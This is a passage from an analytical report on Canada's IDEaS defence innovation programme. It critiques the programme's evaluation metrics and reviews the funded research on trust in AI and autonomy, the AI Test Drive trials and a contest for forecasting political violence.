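All the clients agreed that the challenges they had submitted were or would be beneficial to DND/CAF, and 93 per cent agreed that the potential solutions addressed the problems accurately. No whole number out of 19 gives 93 per cent, so some clients must have skipped the second question. More importantly, the clients were judging problems they had chosen themselves, and potential solutions rather than finished ones. Their answers show goodwill and perhaps that the solutions are promising, but they can't replace a test of the products.

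The analysts had more doubts. Seventy-four per cent disagreed that IDEaS had the strategic direction it needed to prioritise challenges, and 60 per cent disagreed that it had effective metrics for tracking progress. Some wrote that most of the metrics did not measure outcomes. Their criticism is more credible because they worked for the programme. They were not hostile to it, as 78 per cent thought the innovations were as close as possible to what the client had originally intended.

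All six innovators wanted more contact with the clients. A developer of AI aids who rarely meets operators has little chance to learn which errors they would catch or which explanations would help them under pressure. Programme managers reported having too few integrators to manage the challenges. They were also wary of giving participants an unfair advantage in later procurement.

Innovators most often asked "what happens next?", and IDEaS had no clear answer. Managers said the programme had not reached the point where DND/CAF could buy a developed solution, and that acquisition had not been part of its original scope. A company could meet every requirement and receive about $1.2 million without having a route to a customer.

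The evaluators also left for later any assessment of IDEaS's most important target, which is for 20 per cent of its projects to result in "useful advice, adoption, integration or eventual procurement". That would be about 125 of the 624 projects funded by August 2022. But the target counts a helpful technical report the same as a system in daily use, so IDEaS could meet it without the forces buying anything. A better measure would count advice, adoption and purchases separately.

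### Why 79 per cent is not a success rate

The evaluators counted 150 awards to organisations that had reached the second milestone of a Competitive Projects challenge, "representing 79%" of projects that had received funding for a higher level of development. This percentage is easy to misread because it covers only projects that had already won further funding. It implies a total of about 190 such projects (150 ÷ 0.79).

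That total cannot include everyone who started, because the first two calls alone produced 207 first-stage projects (160 + 47) and more calls followed. According to the published lists, 89 of those 207 projects (70 + 19) advanced, or 43 per cent. This is a more useful progression rate, although it covers only two calls.

The 150 awards are also hard to reconcile with the lists. The evaluators attributed them to 16 challenges, although the 89 projects from the first two calls alone cover 25. The evaluators did not explain the discrepancy, which may come from a different definition or set of projects.

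Even the 43 per cent figure measures only whether DND/CAF paid for another stage. IDEaS easily exceeded the 10 per cent target it had set itself for further funding, and it also exceeded its targets for attracting proposals and starting projects. None of these figures measures whether the resulting products were used.

### The programme's response

The evaluators recommended strengthening strategic direction, increasing engagement and making more use of grants, on which IDEaS had spent only 42 per cent of the available money. They made no recommendations on metrics or adoption, despite their findings on both. The department promised a framework for sourcing challenges, a report on governance options and a concept paper on grants, all due by the end of 2024. These could be useful, but they would do little directly for a company waiting for a buyer.

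In its 2022–23 annual report, the Department of National Defence repeated the evaluators' favourable summary almost word for word but left out the next sentence, which was about weaknesses. It also described the Test Drive pipeline as "full", with 20 candidate products. By then, the department had started only four Test Drives, including one for a heating system.

The Department of National Defence gave a more substantial response in 2024–25. It reported that applicants had asked for clearer challenges, earlier contact with users and stronger routes to adoption, which largely matched the evaluators' findings. It introduced the first version of an online application portal, raised the funding limits and said forces personnel were helping to define problems and guide development. Moving innovations into use became its "number one priority", and IDEaS worked with the federal procurement department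 on more flexible contracts and clearer routes to purchase.

Larger contracts should help companies stay in business between a prototype and a sale, but they do not provide a buyer. Most of the procurement work was still exploratory in 2024–25. Ecopia later received a contract for operational use, so a sale is possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often sales happen.

The metrics have changed less. The department's headline performance figures for 2024–25 were six challenges launched, 83 agreements signed and $63.3 million invested. The department gave no figure for the share of projects that had led to useful advice, adoption or procurement. Under the five-year rule, the next evaluation is due around 2028.

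## What research papers, field tests and a forecasting contest showed

IDEaS has also paid for research papers, field tests and a forecasting contest that provide evidence on whether the work it funded performed well. The papers report experiments under controlled conditions, which can isolate the effect of one thing, such as an explanation. Field tests add real users with their own data and deadlines. In the forecasting contest, predictions are checked against what happened. So far, measurements have been published only for the papers.

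### The six micro-nets on trust

The Department of National Defence gave six micro-nets a total of $8,953,895 under its first trust call. The questions below for McGill, York's second team and Concordia paraphrase the project titles.

| Lead | Award | Question | Partners include |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMaster | $1,479,441 | How to measure trust in autonomous systems that give medical advice | A Hamilton hospital network; Toronto |
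| York (SENTRYNET) | $1,480,884 | How soldiers, civilians and a sentry robot can develop trust | CrossWing; CloudConstable |
| McGill | $1,499,577 | How people and automation can share control through interfaces that adapt | Waterloo; Dalhousie; Laval |
| York (second team) | $1,499,578 | How people can cooperate with autonomous systems that adapt | C3 Human Factors Consulting; Nipissing |
| Calgary (AutoDefence) | $1,496,021 | How to improve autonomous decisions, measure the mental load on human teammates and predict what people will do | Toronto; McGill; Waterloo |
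| Concordia | $1,498,394 | How teams of unmanned vehicles can withstand faults and cyber attacks | Windsor; Rockwell Collins |

Concordia's project is about whether machines deserve trust, while SENTRYNET is about whether people trust them. Operators could still refuse to use a fleet even if it recovered from every attack.

The McMaster and Calgary agreements ran from October 2019 to December 2023. The expected result of both, one of which was the Department of National Defence's *Quantifying Trust in Autonomous Medical Advisory Systems*, was a "critical mass" of researchers and trained people. A team could achieve that without showing that any operator made better decisions, and publication counts don't show that either. *UCalgary chosen for IDEaS Micro-Network* (Goodman, 2021) reported that the Calgary lead's own group had published seven papers by August 2021, towards the end of the second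 year.

The Department of National Defence's *SENTRYNET* describes a sentry robot's relationships with the personnel who work with it and with visitors to a facility. York University reports findings from what is probably the same work. It doesn't say who funded the work, but it describes a security robot that Michael Jenkin's group studied with Cloud Constable, a SENTRYNET partner. People generally preferred security robots to look like men and health-care robots to look like women. York doesn't report the sample size or how strong the preference was.

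Appearance is also a poor reason to rely on a machine. If visitors obeyed a male-looking sentry more readily, the robot would have gained trust without becoming more reliable. Jenkin's group also asked who is responsible when a robot that can use force makes a mistake, or even when it acts correctly, and changing the robot's face doesn't answer that question.

### What makes clinicians trust AI

The McMaster team dealt most directly with explanation. *Factors influencing trust in medical artificial intelligence for healthcare professionals* (2022), by Tucci, Saary and Doyle, reviewed articles on what leads health professionals to trust AI that helps with diagnosis and treatment. Saary also worked at the Canadian Forces Environmental Medicine Establishment. From 194 articles published between 2000 and July 2021, the team selected 57 and found 42 factors in them. Explainability came up most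 often, in 23 articles (40 per cent), and the team concluded that it appeared to be the most important.

The count supports a weaker conclusion than that. The team used the number of articles as a stand-in for importance, and acknowledged that researchers might be concentrating on the wrong things. The count of 23 also covers only articles that discussed explainability qualitatively, a category the team defined as work without participants, such as reviews and perspective pieces. Education and usability came up most often in the purely quantitative articles, which included studies with participants, although explainability was among the leading factors there too.

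Much of the case for explainability came from people writing about clinicians. In the data from clinicians themselves, training and easy-to-use software mattered at least as much. If the same holds for radar operators, a week of training might do more than an explanation on the screen. Tucci and colleagues also warned against over-trust, as DND/CAF later did in their 2026 trust call.

The McMaster group then surveyed experts in engineering, computer science, medicine, aerospace and defence. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022) reported the first stage of a Delphi study, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions so that researchers can see where its members agree. Each expert named the top three challenges in adopting AI and the top three issues of trust. The team sorted the resulting 248 concepts into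 33 groups and published definitions of 22 top-ranked terms.

Doyle and colleagues do not give the size of the panel. If each person gave six answers and each answer contained one concept, 248 concepts would require at least 42 people. Because this was only the first round, the paper reports what the experts worried about and leaves measuring their agreement to later rounds.

The definitions are useful mainly because they show how unsettled the vocabulary is. The team found it unclear exactly how "transparency" is used, and noted that some writers use it interchangeably with "explainability". The team's definition of trust concerns "delegation without supervision", which fits an autopilot better than most of what DND/CAF have asked for. An operator who reviews every alert is still supervising the system and has to decide whether to believe each one. A questionnaire based on the McMaster definition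 could miss that judgement.

### Which robot should the operator help?

The most detailed measurements come from *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (2021), whose subject matches that of the McGill micro-net. Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, of McGill and Waterloo, designed a system that advises a few operators on which of many robots to help.

In the model, each robot works through a series of tasks and may get stuck at any of them. A stuck robot stays stuck until an operator takes over, and each operator can help only one robot at a time. Calculating the best assignment for the whole fleet is possible in principle, but the number of combined states grows too fast. A robot with seven tasks has 15 possible states, since it can be working or stuck at each task, or finished. Two such robots have 225 combined states, and ten have about 577 billion.

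Dahiya and colleagues avoid this by scoring each robot separately with a number called a Whittle index. The calculation works as follows:

1. Let *C* be the ordinary cost of one time step for a robot, which depends on its state and on whether an operator is helping.
2. Add a charge λ for the operator's time. The cost becomes *C* + λ*a*, where *a* is 1 if an operator helps and 0 if not.
3. When λ is low, helping is worthwhile. When λ is high, it is cheaper to leave the robot alone. The robot's index is the value of λ at which the two choices have the same expected long-run cost.
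4. With *M* operators, help the *M* robots with the highest indices.

Suppose one robot is stuck in a pothole and has an index of 5. Another, with an index of 7, is still moving but is about to enter an alley where it would be very hard to free. The index rule sends the operator to the moving robot, whereas a simple rule of helping whichever robot is stuck would send the operator to the one in the pothole.

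The team first compared this rule with the optimum in 100 simulated problems with up to four robots and two operators, running each problem 100,000 times. The rule's cost stayed within 1.13 times the optimum. In larger problems, where they could not compute the optimum, the index rule beat the simple rule and the other fast methods they tried. With nine robots and three operators, the index rule took under two millionths of a second to choose, against about 62 seconds for a method that looked two steps ahead.

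The index is meaningful only if raising λ never turns a robot that should be left alone into one that should be helped. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 random problems had this property, depending on how heavily the model discounted future costs. The team's quick test for the property was much stricter and confirmed it in only 452 to 700 of the problems.

All of this happened in simulation, without human operators. The model assumes that all operators are equally skilled, that the robots do not affect one another and that the system already knows how likely each robot is to fail. It also assumes that operators follow the advice, which a trust micro-net would want to test. Ignoring a stuck robot to help a working one looks wrong, and an operator who didn't trust the advice would probably help the stuck robot and lose the benefit. An explanation might help, and researchers could test this by giving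 it to half of a group of operators and comparing the two halves' choices.

None of these three papers tested operators with a working system, although other papers from the micro-nets may have done so.

### Micro-nets for first responders

Unlike the first trust call, *Lighting the Path with AI* requires a user on every team. The Canadian Safety and Security Program, managed by DRDC's Centre for Security Science, runs the challenge for police, fire and paramedic services with support from IDEaS. Under the program's *Innovation Networks Applicant Guide*, each micro-net must include a provincial, territorial or municipal government organisation to represent the people who would use the work.

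The Department of National Defence reported that it had selected six projects, with up to $2 million available for each over three years. According to the guide, expected spending was about $9 million, an average of $1.5 million per project, compared with a possible maximum of $12 million. The projects include work on analysing large amounts of data for emergency managers, giving crews information in the field, spotting trends across the emergency services and weighing options during a disaster. The department describes the projects' aims but does not name the teams or give results. Funding can continue until the end of June 2027, so final results are not yet due.

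Having a user on the team should prevent some basic mistakes. A fire service, for example, can point out early that crews won't read a paragraph of explanation on the way to a fire. But a city that has spent three years helping to design a tool may judge it leniently, so the best test would use a fire service that had no part in the project.

### The three AI Test Drives

Test Drives come much closer to real use. The three involving AI had contracts totalling $23.8 million, more than two and a half times the cost of the six trust micro-nets.

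| Product | Contract | Tested by | Ended | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sapper Labs' cyber defence platform | $7.5 million | Canada's special operations forces | December 2022 | Evaluation "successfully completed" |
| Ecopia's mapping software | $5.8 million | Canadian Forces Intelligence Command | May 2024 | Automation can speed up analysis and reduce analysts' workload |
| TerraSense's MIST | $10.5 million | No unit named | August 2024 | Combining sensors improves detection and tracking in cluttered settings |

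Sapper Labs' platform uses AI to find harmful activity on important networks and help cyber teams respond. When the trial ended, the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces were looking forward to reviewing the results, according to IDEaS's *Program of Work updates*. A year later, the department called the evaluation a success but did not say what the platform had to do to pass.

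Ecopia's software makes maps from satellite images and picks out objects such as buildings, cars and ships. IDEaS's objective for the trial was to speed up the whole cycle from requesting an image to sending out the finished intelligence, but the official lesson covers only the analysis. Faster analysis would help less if, for example, analysts still waited two days for the image.

TerraSense's MIST (Multimodal Input Surveillance and Tracking) is a hardware and software system that detects and follows people, vehicles and other objects in video from drones and other sensors. The lesson that several sensors work better than one is plausible, but the department didn't report how many vehicles MIST found or how many the drone camera found alone. If MIST found 90 of 100 vehicles and the camera alone found 88, a commander might not want to pay for the extra sensors, but the case for them would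 be strong if the camera found only 50.

The annual reports give no accuracy, error rates or hours saved for any of the three. The lessons are more about types of technology than about these products. For example, "Automated feature extraction can significantly accelerate geospatial analysis" would be true whether Ecopia's software had done brilliantly or had done poorly but shown promise. In the same report, the Department of National Defence published a similar lesson for the heating project at Kingston, which was still under way. This suggests that the lessons were not always drawn from finished tests.

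DND/CAF have a good reason to withhold some results, because an adversary who knew that MIST lost track of vehicles under trees could use tree cover to avoid being tracked. That reason applies less to how many hours analysts saved, or whether they were still using the software six months later.

The best public evidence from the Test Drives is therefore Ecopia's later contract for operational use, which Ouandji reported. It is stronger evidence than the official lesson because the buyer presumably knew how the trial had gone. But it doesn't show how accurate the software is, since a buyer may accept many errors in a tool that saves enough time.

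### Forecasting political violence

IDEaS's *Fast forward* contest could produce clearer evidence than the research papers or field tests. It asked for models that forecast deaths from armed and political conflict over a set period. The reference data come from the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which covers past deaths and conflicts along with geography, population, economies, institutions, protest and welfare. Ten entrants received $25,000 each, and the best three will receive $150,000, $75,000 and $50,000.

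Each forecast must come with a machine-generated explanation of how the model reached it or how the model behaves. This is stricter than the fusion calls, where DND/CAF wanted explanations but did not require them. The prizes go to the best combinations of forecast and explanation.

IDEaS asks for forecasts that are "accurate and precise" but does not state a scoring formula or how much the explanation counts. The winner could depend on the formula. In the invented example below, two entrants forecast deaths in four countries.

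| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Entrant A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
| Entrant B | 50 | 50 | 60 | 950 |

One common method averages the squared errors, and the lowest score wins. Entrant A's only error in four forecasts is 500, so A scores 500² ÷ 4 = 62,500. Entrant B is wrong by 50 every time, so B scores 2,500 and wins.

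Another method adds 1 to each number and takes the logarithm before comparing, which makes proportions matter more than totals. By this method, A scores about 0.12 and B about 8.5, so A wins easily. A underestimated a war that everyone knew about, while B predicted violence in two peaceful countries. B's mistake seems worse in a contest about finding "flashpoints", since analysts would waste time on false alarms. But neither entrant had to predict a new war, which is the hardest and most useful thing such a model could do.

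Wars also tend to continue from one month to the next, so a forecast that repeats last month's deaths can score well while missing every new conflict. IDEaS should score this forecast alongside the ten entrants' models, because if the winner couldn't beat it, none of the ten would be useful.

The explanations need a different test. An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model is wrong, and a fluent explanation might persuade an analyst to accept a bad forecast. A fair test would give analysts a mix of good and bad forecasts, some with explanations, and check whether the explanations helped them reject the bad ones. A micro-net could run this as a controlled experiment.

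The Department of National Defence expected to announce the winners in fall 2026, two years after the launch, but no announcement is known as of early December. A list of winners will show only who did best over one period, and a single large war might have decided the ranking. If IDEaS also publishes the forecasts and the scoring formula, anyone will be able to check the results against later deaths, whereas nobody outside DND/CAF can check the results of the Test Drives.
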